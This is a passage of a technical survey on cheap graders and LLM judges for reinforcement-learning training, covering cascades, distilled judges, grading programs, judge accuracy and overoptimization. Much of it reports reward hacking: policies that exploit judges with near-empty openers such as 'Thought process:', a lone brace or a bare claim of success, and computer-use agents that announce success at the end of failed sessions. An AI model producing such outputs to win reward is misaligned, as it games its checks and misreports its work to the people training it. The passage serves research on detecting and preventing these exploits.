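It costs less to drop the rubric and ask the judge for one overall mark. Weng and colleagues compared this with separate requests for each criterion on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a grader ranks better answers above worse ones. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, as the judge, the overall mark scored 80.0 and separate criteria scored 77.0. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, an older and weaker model, separate criteria did better, scoring 72.2 against 66.3 for the overall mark.

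In training, the rubric improved writing more than the overall mark did, although the overall mark had scored slightly higher on the ranking benchmark. The team used the newer judge to train a 7-billion-parameter policy, and its score on WritingBench, a writing benchmark, rose from 50.4 to 53.2 with the overall mark and to 57.9 with the rubric. Grading with a single request therefore lost more than half of the improvement. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey explicit instructions, the policies scored 64.6 and 64.7. Using both grading methods gave the best results. Adding one overall mark to the rubric raised the newer judge's ranking score from 77.0 to 84.7 and required one more request per rollout.

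Weng's team also turned off the judge's reasoning for criteria with a weight of 1 or 2. They report no noticeable loss in preliminary trials but give no figures. An error on a light criterion changes the reward very little, but it can still determine which rollout the update favors. Suppose four rollouts do equally well on the heavy criteria, and an error on a light one gives them rewards of 0.85, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80. The original GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is small here, and gives the overrated rollout an advantage of +1.5, the same as a single pass would get alongside three failures. Weng's team left out the division, which keeps the effect of such errors small.

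Some criteria do not need a judge. Before training, the team had a language model write small programs that check length limits, required words and formatting. Adding these checks to the reward raised the policy's IFEval score from 65.7 to 69.2. A program that keeps crashing during training counts as a failed check, so a good answer can be wrongly marked as failing.

### One verdict for several rollouts

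GRPO compares rollouts only within a group, so a judge could rank all the answers to a prompt in one request and read each answer once. But a ranking puts one answer first even when all of them are wrong. If the judge ranks four wrong answers and the trainer assigns rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, the centered advantages run from +0.5 to −0.5, and training pushes the policy toward the top-ranked wrong answer. Under separate grading, the four would tie. Ranking may be useful in writing, where quality is a matter of degree, but it can do harm where answers are either right or wrong.

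In tasks with a short final answer, many rollouts give the same answer, so the trainer can store the judge's verdict and reuse it for all of them. If that verdict is wrong, they all get the wrong reward. Long reports almost never match word for word, so storing verdicts saves few judge calls there. The trainer also has to discard stored verdicts whenever the rubric changes.

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) checks only the most common answer among the eight rollouts the policy writes for each mathematics problem. A program extracts the final answers and counts how often each appears. The system then translates the problem and the most common answer into Lean, a language for formal proofs, and searches for a proof. If it finds one, every rollout with that answer earns 1 and the others earn 0. With 128 problems per step, the system checks 128 answers instead of grading 1,024 rollouts.

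On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers that the proof system accepted were correct, compared with 75.9% for a language-model judge. The proof system accepted 88.0% of the correct answers, and the judge accepted 96.1%. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with JURY-RL averaged 43.9% over nine benchmarks, matching a policy trained on answer keys and exceeding the 41.6% of a policy trained with the judge. But JURY-RL and training with the judge differ in the checker as well as in the number of checks, so the result does not show how much accuracy a trainer loses by checking one answer per group.

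When the search finds no proof, the answer may be wrong or the system may have failed to prove a correct one. Chen and colleagues tried several rewards for groups of answers with no proof. Rewarding the most common answer anyway gave an average of 34.2%, compared with 41.4% for rewarding the majority with no proof check. Giving every answer in these groups zero reward reached 43.2%.

Their preferred fallback, which produced the 43.9%, gives the most common answer a slight penalty and spreads rewards among the others according to how many rollouts agree. Suppose five rollouts answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 9. The rewards are about −0.002 for each 12, +0.108 for each 15 and −0.204 for the 9. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are about −0.02, +1.1 and −2.1, so the update mostly pushes the policy toward 15 and away from 9. If 12 was correct and only the proof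 failed, training reinforces a wrong answer. The fallback beat zero reward by only 0.7 to 1.9 points across three policies, and zero reward is simpler and cannot reinforce an unproven answer.

JURY-RL works only with answers that a program can compare and a system can prove, which rules out essays and research reports. A trainer can save on grading those by leaving out prompts whose rollouts are likely to earn identical rewards, since grading them costs money and teaches the policy nothing. RollPacker's review of related work describes a method that uses earlier rewards to remove such prompts before the policy generates anything, which saves the cost of generation as well as grading. But if every rollout on a prompt fools the judge, the rewards are also identical, so the trainer would drop the prompt as solved.

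### A cheap check before the judge

In a cascade, a cheap check grades every rollout and passes only some to the strong judge. The trainer has to decide whether the judge gets the rollouts the check rejected or the ones it accepted. Suppose a step has 1,000 rollouts, of which 300 are good. The check accepts 240 of the good ones and 70 of the bad ones, and the judge makes no mistakes.

| Rollouts sent to the judge | Rollouts judged | Bad rollouts rewarded | Good rollouts not rewarded |
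|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| Rejected by the cheap check | 690 | 70 | 0 |
| Accepted by the cheap check | 310 | 0 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Sending the judge only the rollouts that the cheap check rejects corrects false negatives. This suits mathematics, where a rule-based checker may reject a correct answer because of how the policy wrote it. *TinyV* (2025) uses this order, with a small language model as the second grader. This order doesn't catch exploits, since a rollout that fools the cheap check never reaches the judge. If an exploit spreads until the check accepts 470 of the bad rollouts, the judge grades 290 rollouts instead of 690. Grading then costs less and the pass rate rises, so the trainer could mistake the exploit for progress.

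Sending only the rollouts that the cheap check accepts to the strong judge catches exploits of the check, provided the judge recognizes them. JURY-RL works this way, with a vote as the cheap check and a proof as the strong one. Good rollouts that the cheap check rejects still earn no reward, so the policy may learn to avoid correct answers in a form that the check does not recognize.

The judge's mistakes matter more when it reads the rejected rollouts. Suppose it wrongly accepts 10% of bad rollouts and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. If it reads the 690 rejected rollouts, it recovers 57 of the 60 good ones but also accepts 63 bad ones, so the number of rewarded bad rollouts rises from 70 to 133. If it reads the 310 accepted rollouts instead, the number of rewarded bad rollouts falls from 70 to 7, but the number of unrewarded good ones rises from 60 to 72. Sending the judge the accepted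 rollouts is therefore better for a trainer who worries mainly about reward hacking.

That choice costs more as the policy improves and more rollouts pass the cheap check. At the medical run's 23 cents per rollout, judging 310 rollouts costs about $71 a step, and judging 800 costs $184. Once most rollouts pass, the cascade saves little unless the trainer sends the judge only a sample of them.

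## Choosing a smaller grader and testing it before training

If the strong judge is still too expensive after these savings, the trainer needs a cheaper way to grade the rollouts. They can use a smaller judge unmodified, train a small model to reproduce the strong judge's verdicts, or have a strong model write grading programs once and run them at almost no cost. All of these can score well on the usual test, which compares their verdicts with those of people or a stronger judge on a fixed set of outputs, but that test misses much of what goes wrong in training.

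### What a cheaper judge misses

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy falls as judges of computer-using agents get cheaper. They recorded agents built on four model families as they worked on websites, phones, and Windows and Ubuntu desktops, in sessions of up to 100 steps. Three people labeled each session as a success or a failure, and two senior reviewers settled the disagreements. The full set has 1,019 sessions, 43% of them successes. A hard subset has 284 sessions, 30% of them successes, and consists mostly of sessions on which the annotators had disagreed.

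The team tested 27 judges, giving each the text of every step and the last five screenshots. Grading the full set once cost about $100 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5. The table compares these two with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which did best on the hard sessions among judges that cost under $3. The next two rows show Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, before and after the team trained it as a judge and renamed it OS-Shepherd-9B.

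| Judge | Cost to grade the full set | Accuracy, full set | Accuracy, hard set | Hard successes accepted | Hard failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about $100 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | $45 | 89.5% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | under $3 | 87.0% | 57.0% | 86.0% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | not given | 76.7% | 39.4% | 97.7% | 14.1% |
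| OS-Shepherd-9B | $1.36 | 86.1% | 60.2% | 66.3% | 57.6% |
| Rejecting every session | nothing | 57% | 70% | 0% | 100% |

On the full set, Gemini 3 Flash is less than three points behind Opus at about a fortieth of the price. On the hard set, it is almost 13 points behind. Accuracy is a poor measure there, because a grader that rejects everything would tie with Opus. Balanced accuracy, the average of the last two columns, avoids that problem and reduces the gap to 4.5 points, but it doesn't separate false positives from false negatives. False positives are the errors that training can amplify, and Gemini 3 Flash accepts 56% of the hard failures, compared with 30% for Opus.

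Even the small gap on the full set matters when the policy is weak. Suppose the policy succeeds in 100 of 1,000 sessions and each judge errs at its full-set rate. Opus would accept 91 successes and 100 failures, while the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash would accept 97 successes and 182 failures. About half of the sessions rewarded under Opus would be real successes, compared with about a third under Gemini 3 Flash.

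Most judges err toward accepting failures. Across the 27 judges, wrongly accepted failures outnumbered wrongly rejected successes by three to one, and two-thirds of all errors came from accepting an unfinished task. This is probably because judges rely on the agent's own account. When the team removed the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, 22.7% of verdicts changed, compared with 5 to 7% when they changed the screenshots. An agent that announces success at the end of a failed session therefore has a good chance of earning the reward. Removing all of this text isn't a solution, because it lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. Removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, which may be acceptable.

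A majority vote of three top judges beat the best single judge by only about a point, because the judges tend to fail on the same sessions.

### Distilling a strong judge

A distilled grader learns from a strong judge's verdicts. The trainer pays for those verdicts once, so the fee does not grow with the length of the run. The *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform, uses this method to turn an agent judge's verdicts into a reward.

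The trainer first collects rollouts that vary in quality and style, because a student trained on only one model's output may learn that model's habits instead of the difference between good and bad work. Sun and colleagues used sessions from five model families and deliberately collected many failures. In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained graders for general questions, using answers from models of different families and sizes.

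The strong judge then labels the rollouts. A student trained on one judge's labels learns that judge's bias, so *OSReward* gave each session to several strong judges and kept only the sessions on which nearly all of them agreed, about 85% of the total. This filter removes doubtful labels, but it also removes the sessions that are hardest to judge, and it cannot remove errors that the judges share.

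Labeling data for a smaller grader can cost more than the grader saves. The team's pool held 321,631 verdicts, which would have cost about $14,000 at the price of a GPT-5.5 verdict on the benchmark. The team estimates that a modest training run, with 200 updates on 16 tasks and 16 rollouts per task, needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B. At those prices, the savings would cover the labeling after about six runs. For one or two runs, it would be cheaper to use the strong judge directly or distill from a much smaller set.

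Next, the student trains on the labels. The simplest label records which of two answers the strong judge preferred, and the student learns it with the same log-odds objective as other reward models. This label leaves out how much better the preferred answer was. Zhou and colleagues have the strong judge score both answers and train the student to reproduce the difference:

loss = ((r₁ − r₂) − (s₁ − s₂))²

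The student's scores are r₁ and r₂, and the strong judge's are s₁ and s₂. If the judge gives 8 and 5 while the student gives 2 and 1, the loss is (1 − 3)² = 4. With a preference label, the loss would be only 0.31 because the student already has the order right.

Two answers to the same question often differ in length and formatting as well as quality, and the student can learn to grade by length and formatting instead. The team therefore had the strong judge repair the worse answer with as few changes as possible. In their example, the worse answer recommends L[0] for the last element of a Python list, and the repair changes only L[0] to L[-1].

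With GPT-4o as the strong judge, a student with 3 billion parameters scored 70.3 on RewardBench, another ranking test for graders, when it learned from plain preferences. When it was trained with score differences, repaired answers and an extra objective that preserves its language ability, it scored 79.5, close to GPT-4o's 82.4. On the hard items of a second benchmark, RM-Bench, this better-trained student got 32.2% right and GPT-4o got 48.2%, although the student did slightly better than GPT-4o on the easy items. The student that learned from plain preferences got only 13.6% of the hard items right, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had probably learned a cue that points toward the worse answer.

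A student can also learn to write the judge's reasoning before the verdict, as OS-Shepherd does. Mixing the styles of several judges made its early training unstable, so most of its examples use one judge's text. It was then trained with GRPO on failed sessions that it rejected on some attempts and accepted on others.

Training mainly made the model stricter. It caught 57.6% of the hard failures, up from 14.1%, but accepted 66.3% of the hard successes, down from 97.7%. OS-Shepherd-9B closes about half of the gap between Gemini 3 Flash and Opus in catching failures. Its balanced accuracy on the hard set is 61.9%, lower than Gemini 3 Flash's 65.2%, so the team's claim that it closes most of the gap to the best judges is too generous for hard sessions. It is still the better of the two cheap judges for a trainer whose main worry is reward hacking. A 35-billion-parameter student reached 64.3%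 balanced accuracy, so size helped only a little.

The last step is to test the student on rollouts from elsewhere. On three outside benchmarks, OS-Shepherd agreed with the benchmarks' own checks more often than any general open model did, including one about 44 times its size. But it was grading recorded sessions, and no agent trained against it in the team's main experiments, so these results do not show how accurate it stays when a policy adapts to it.

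### Programs written once by a strong model

In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) had a strong model, Claude Opus 4.6, write 80 Python programs. Each program reads a question and an answer and scores an aspect of quality, such as logical coherence. When comparing two answers, a program votes for the higher-scoring one, or abstains if the scores are close. The team used 500 labeled examples to set the margin for abstaining and to select the best programs, which left fewer than 20. A statistical model estimates each program's reliability from how the programs agree with one another, and weights its vote accordingly.

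For one dataset, writing the programs cost $7.21, while labeling 20,000 pairs of answers with GPT-4 would have cost an estimated $363.97, about 50 times as much. The saving grows with the number of pairs. Across five datasets, the programs chose the preferred answer 78.1% of the time, matching the open model OLMo-2-13B-Instruct at about 47 times its speed. GPT-5 with reasoning reached 85.7%.

The team also trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the programs' labels. It scored 55.8 on RewardBench, compared with 52.2 for the same model trained on GPT-4's labels. With a second training dataset, the scores were 61.6 and 57.5. The model trained on GPT-4's labels did better on test pairs from the training datasets, scoring 97.2% against 92.2% in one case and 90.2% against 82.8% in the other. GPT-4 had labeled those datasets, which probably favored that model. The programs were a good substitute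 for GPT-4's labels in this experiment, but neither set of labels produced a good grader. All four RewardBench scores are low compared with the 70.3 of Zhou and colleagues' plain-preference student, which started from the same base model and trained on half as many pairs.

A policy that trained directly against such programs could probably exploit them, although the team did not try this in its main experiments. One program measures how similar the words are in successive parts of an answer and subtracts points for contradictions and cut-off text. A wrong answer can still score well on these measures. Some programs also give points for numbered lists, bullets and headings that end in a colon.

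With code, a person or a coding agent can find such a bonus and delete it. After a coding agent removed the formatting bonuses, decorative formatting changed the verdict in 13.7% of test cases, down from 23.1%. The repair was incomplete, since the decorated answer won slightly more often than before (53.3% compared with 48.9%).

The programs may be more useful as a fast first check in a cascade. When the team sent only the uncertain pairs to OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, accuracy was 5 points higher than with that model alone, and grading ran at 2.9 times the speed. Exploits would still get through, because an answer that satisfies every program gets a confident vote and so isn't sent to the model.

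### Why agreement is the wrong test

Teams often report how closely a grader agrees with people or a stronger judge, as Mahmoud and colleagues did for their reference panel. Agreement is an average over the test outputs, so an error that only rare outputs trigger barely affects it. Suppose one answer in 10,000 has a peculiar form that the grader wrongly accepts 60% of the time. A test of 2,500 answers will probably contain no such answer, and even at its usual rate the form would add only 0.006 percentage points to the measured error. But training reinforces the answers the grader accepts, so this form could come to make up most of the policy's output, and the test result would no longer apply.

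In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a training run that collapsed and revealed a form of answer that the judge wrongly accepted. The judge, an open 72-billion-parameter model called Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared the policy's answer with the correct one and replied yes or no. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", but the judge kept accepting them.

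The team then gave ten existing judges a set of near-empty answers to questions from five datasets. The answers included a blank space, a colon and openers such as "Thought process:". On a set of general-knowledge questions, the 72-billion-parameter judge accepted "Thought process:" 67.0% of the time, GPT-4o 28.9%, OpenAI's o1 3.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.5%. Larger models were not always safer, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted near-empty answers 9.0% of the time, averaged over ten of them, and the 72-billion-parameter version accepted them 51.4% of the time.

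One of the ten was a 7-billion-parameter grader distilled from 160,000 verdicts by the same 72-billion-parameter model. It accepted "Thought process:" on only 0.5% of the general-knowledge questions, so a distilled grader does not necessarily repeat its teacher's errors. On a second set of open-ended questions, it accepted the phrase 10.9% of the time, so a test on the first set alone would have missed the problem.

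To repair the grader, the team had GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 of the training questions, kept only the first sentence of each answer and labeled it as incorrect. None of the ten test strings appeared among these examples. A new 7-billion-parameter grader, trained on the original data plus these examples, accepted "Thought process:" on 2.0% of the open-ended questions. A 32-billion-parameter version still accepted a lone comma on 5.1% of them.

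The repaired grader and the original both had a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 with GPT-4o, so this measure of agreement beyond chance did not distinguish them. GPT-4o is also a doubtful standard because it often accepted "Thought process:" itself.

Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt also reduced the problem substantially, but asking the judge to reason first or taking a majority vote did not reliably help. All these measurements use fixed strings, so they do not show what a policy would find once those strings stop working. A trainer can also retrain the student on new rollouts during the run.

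### Predicting which exploit comes first

A list of answers that fool the grader does not reveal which of them a policy will use. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine two rates that a trainer can measure in advance. One is the share p of the starting policy's rollouts that show a given pattern. The other is the grader's false-positive rate, FPR, which is the share of prompts on which it accepts that pattern. For a step with N rollouts, the pattern's exposure is

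exposure = N × p × FPR

A pattern's exposure is the number of false rewards it earns per step at the start of training. With 256 rollouts per step, a pattern that makes up 4% of them and fools the grader 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1. One that always fools the grader but makes up only 0.3% of rollouts has an exposure of 0.8.

The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems against seven judges and tracked 14 known patterns, such as a lone brace, an opening phrase or a bare claim that the answer is correct. They tried each pattern on 471 problems to measure false-positive rates and sampled 4,000 rollouts to measure how often the policy produced each pattern. The patterns appeared in only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 responses, so the team first fine-tuned it briefly on a mix of examples in which each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%.

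Of the 36 main runs, 12 developed an exploit, and in all 12 the first exploit to appear was the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six, and the pattern the policy produced most often in only two. In six further runs, the team included just two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of these simpler measures gave different predictions, and the prediction from exposure was correct in all six.

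Ordinary accuracy did not predict how often the policy would exploit a judge. One judge was 97.9% accurate, and the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from was 93.3% accurate, but the policy exploited that model in only one run of three. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model.

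No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 became established in the main runs. Exploits also appeared only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. A passing attempt gets a larger advantage when most of its group fails, so an accepted exploit got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

When the team repeated two runs with the winning pattern blocked by rule, another exploit appeared only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often eventually replaced the first one, even though some of these replacements had started with exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46.

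The evidence comes from one small policy, 300-step runs and patterns that the team already knew about. Larger policies may find others. Without the fine-tuning, no exploit appeared within 300 steps, but low natural rates do not prove safety. Zhao and colleagues' run collapsed even though no one had deliberately added the openers.

### Predicting when exploits take over

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts the onset of reward hacking, which it defines as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts exploit the grader. For each prompt, its simulator tracks the probability that a rollout is correct, an exploit or something else, without training a language model. At each step it draws simulated rollouts, computes their advantages roughly as GRPO would, and adjusts the probabilities for that prompt and for others. It learns the size of these adjustments from real training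 runs.

The team fitted the simulator on ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, used it to predict the median onset in eight set-ups with a 4-billion-parameter model, and ran each of those set-ups ten times. The predictions were off by 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of the same set-up, so the simulation was both cheaper and more accurate. The correlation between predicted and real order of the set-ups was 0.85 for the simulation and 0.67 for the five runs.

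How often the policy exploited the grader before training did not determine when exploitation began during training. It began earlier with more rollouts per prompt, and moving from easy prompts to hard ones could also bring it forward. The effect of rollouts matters for the grading budget, because exposure also rises with the number of rollouts in a step. If a trainer spends the savings from a cheap grader on more rollouts per prompt, the policy will probably find the grader's errors sooner.

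The team also used the simulator to choose four prompt orderings. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones, and the policy solved slightly more problems honestly before onset.

SimHack needs about ten reference runs on the same pool of prompts and a detector that already recognizes the exploit, so the simulator cannot predict exploits the detector does not recognize. Its tests covered two loopholes planted in coding tasks where programs gave the reward. In one, the policy could write its own test function, and in the other it could memorize the example tests in the prompt. SimHack's accuracy with language-model judges is untested.

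### A test before the full run

1. Have the strong judge grade a few hundred of the starting policy's rollouts, half of them on prompts that the policy finds hard, and compare its verdicts with the cheap grader's. Record false positives and false negatives separately. At the medical run's 23 cents per rollout, 500 rollouts cost $115.
2. Give the cheap grader answers that deserve no reward, such as a blank, a colon, an opener, the first sentence of a real answer and a bare claim of success. For an agent, use failed sessions that end by announcing success. Testing 14 such answers on 471 prompts takes 6,594 requests, which would cost less than $4 at GPT-5-mini's price if they were as long as the medical ones and each verdict took 100 tokens.
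3. Count how often each pattern appears in several thousand of the policy's own rollouts and calculate its exposure. An exposure near or above two is a warning, while a lower figure is only weak reassurance, especially for a long run.
4. Add the accepted failures to the student's training data or block them by rule. Then repeat the first two steps with new strings that were not part of the repair.
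5. Run a short trial on hard prompts and have the strong judge regrade a random sample of rollouts every ten steps or so. If the cheap grader's pass rate rises and the strong judge's does not, change the grader before paying for the full run.

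## What happens when a policy trains against a weak or a strong judge

Before training, a developer can estimate how often a cheap grader errs and which exploit a policy will probably find first. Measuring how much those errors harm the trained policy takes a full training run, so several teams have trained the same policy against graders of different strength and scored the results with a separate, more reliable grader.

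### Larger reward models hold out longer

The design goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements the team needed, so they replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. The gold model also scored the policy's answers, but those scores did not affect the policy's training.

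The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. To compare runs, the team measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point with the KL divergence, which is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R = d × (α − β log d)

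Here α sets how fast the gold score rises early on, and β sets how quickly the gains erode. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β × d. The same α worked for every size of proxy, while β shrank steadily as the proxy grew. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7. With a larger proxy and β at 0.4, it peaks at 1.79 when d is 4.5. The larger proxy allows more useful training, but the gold score still declines after its peak.

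Gao and colleagues link α and β to different kinds of error. If a proxy's errors are random noise, training partly selects answers that the noise happens to favor, which slows improvement without reversing it. The fall in quality probably comes from the policy's answers drifting away from the proxy's training data.

The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold was nearly identical. With only two policy sizes, this is weak evidence about much larger policies. The penalty on divergence that InstructGPT used limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, so it worked like stopping early. The team warns that this result may depend on the settings it used.

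More labels also made the proxies harder to exploit, although the 2022 experiments did not yield a clear formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of labeled comparisons and K is the divergence the trainer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

The gain therefore depends on whichever is smaller, the information in the labels or the freedom to use it. The team explains this by comparing training to picking the best of many random draws using noisy comparisons. The best of 100 draws is much better than the average draw, but the best of 1,000 is only a little better than the best of 100. In their mathematical model, the upper limit on the gain holds however the trainer uses the labels.

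The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. When labels are the limit, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the gain by only about 12% and justifies increasing the divergence budget by only about 2.3 units. This suggests that a trainer who distills a strong judge gets quickly diminishing returns from extra verdicts. The evidence comes from reward models and from selecting or reweighting sampled answers, so it may not carry over exactly to judges or to GRPO.

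### The same policy under two judges

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI compared training against weak and strong language-model judges, using rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, once with each judge on medical questions and once with each on science questions. The four runs had otherwise identical settings. The reference was their panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

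To choose the judges, the team had several models grade the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, then compared each verdict on each criterion with the panel's majority. The table gives false positives and false negatives as shares of all verdicts, so each judge's three figures for a subject add up to about 100%.

| Judge | Agreement: medicine | Agreement: science | False positives: medicine | False positives: science | False negatives: medicine | False negatives: science |
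|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong judge) | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 90.4% | 7.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 13.0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak judge) | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
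| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

Mahmoud's team describes GPT-OSS-120B as substantially more expensive to run than GPT-4o-mini, but gives no prices. A cheap judge can still be accurate. GPT-OSS-20B has about a sixth as many parameters as GPT-OSS-120B and agreed with the panel almost as often, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is larger than GPT-OSS-20B, wrongly accepted about a third of all criteria. No policy in the study trained against GPT-OSS-20B, so the four runs compare an accurate judge with an inaccurate one and do not show how much a trainer has to pay for accuracy.

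To separate real improvement from exploitation, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. Every 25 training steps, they compared its verdicts on 300 test prompts with its verdicts at the previous checkpoint and calculated

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

Suppose the judge starts to credit the warfarin answer for the bleeding warning, worth 5 points, and for suggesting another painkiller, worth 3. If all three panel judges find that the answer gives the warning but suggests no other painkiller, the exploitation rate is 3/8, or 37.5%.

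This estimate is conservative because it requires a unanimous panel. But the policy writes a new answer at each checkpoint, so the judge newly credits some criteria by chance, and its errors on those criteria count toward the estimate even when the policy has learned nothing. The trend over training is therefore more informative than the value at any one checkpoint.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

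In medicine, the judges' ordinary errors explain much of the starting rate of wrong credits. The panel gave the untrained policy about a quarter of the available rubric weight. If the policy really meets a quarter of the criteria, then out of every 100 criteria, GPT-4o-mini correctly credits about 18 and wrongly credits about 10, so over a third of its credits are wrong before training begins. The same calculation gives about 18% for GPT-OSS-120B. Both figures are close to the rates the team measured at the start, but only the weak judge's rate then climbed. The calculation is only a rough guide, because in science it gives 43% for the weak judge, whose measured rate started at 63%.

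The policy still learned something from the weak judge. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The training judge's reward kept rising until about the end, so that reward alone would have given a trainer no reason to stop.

The team found a similar result when it used GPT-4.1 to judge the medical policies on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

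| Training step | Policy trained with GPT-4o-mini | Policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The weak judge's policy peaked at step 200 and then lost about 19% of its gain, based on the paper's scores (its text reports 25%). The strong judge's policy leveled off after step 350. The two policies' scores were close until step 200, and stopping the weak run there would have preserved a gain three quarters as large as the strong run's best. In this experiment, the weak judge mainly limited how long training stayed useful.

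The team repeated the medical run with the weak judge using policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies earned higher rewards from the panel, but the exploitation rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. This fits the earlier finding that policy size had little effect on overoptimization. Each set-up had only one training run, so some of the differences could be chance, although the exploitation rate rose in all four runs with the weak judge.

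The team also sorted all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria in the four main runs by cause, using GPT-5.4 to describe each error. In 36.0% of cases, a criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, such as warning about bleeding without explaining the cause when the criterion asked for both. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer only implied. In 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three causes were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training.

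### A stopping signal that needs no judge

Running three expensive judges at every checkpoint defeats the purpose of a cheap grader. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a substitute, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric into the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric in its instructions and without it:

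gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

The gap is normally negative because answers written with the rubric in view are less probable without it. For example, if the average log-probability per token is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. If the policy instead learns tricks that only the weak judge rewards, the gap stops closing or widens again.

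This works only if the answers written with the rubric stay good, and in these runs they did. In medicine, the untrained policy scored 0.75 with the panel when given the rubric and 0.25 without it. Answers written with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout the weak-judge run.

In the four main runs, the gap and the panel's reward had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 training steps of each other. Across the three policy sizes, stopping when the gap peaked would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping when the training judge's reward peaked. The losses are small either way, partly because the policies trained against the weak judge declined slowly.

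Computing the signal requires 3,000 generated answers per checkpoint and no judge fees. A trainer can use it to decide when to stop, but not to identify the rollouts in which the policy cheated. All the runs used policies from one model family, and training records alone cannot reveal exploits in general. The gap also measures progress toward the rubric, so it probably cannot detect a policy that satisfies a bad rubric without cheating.

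### What a better judge does not fix

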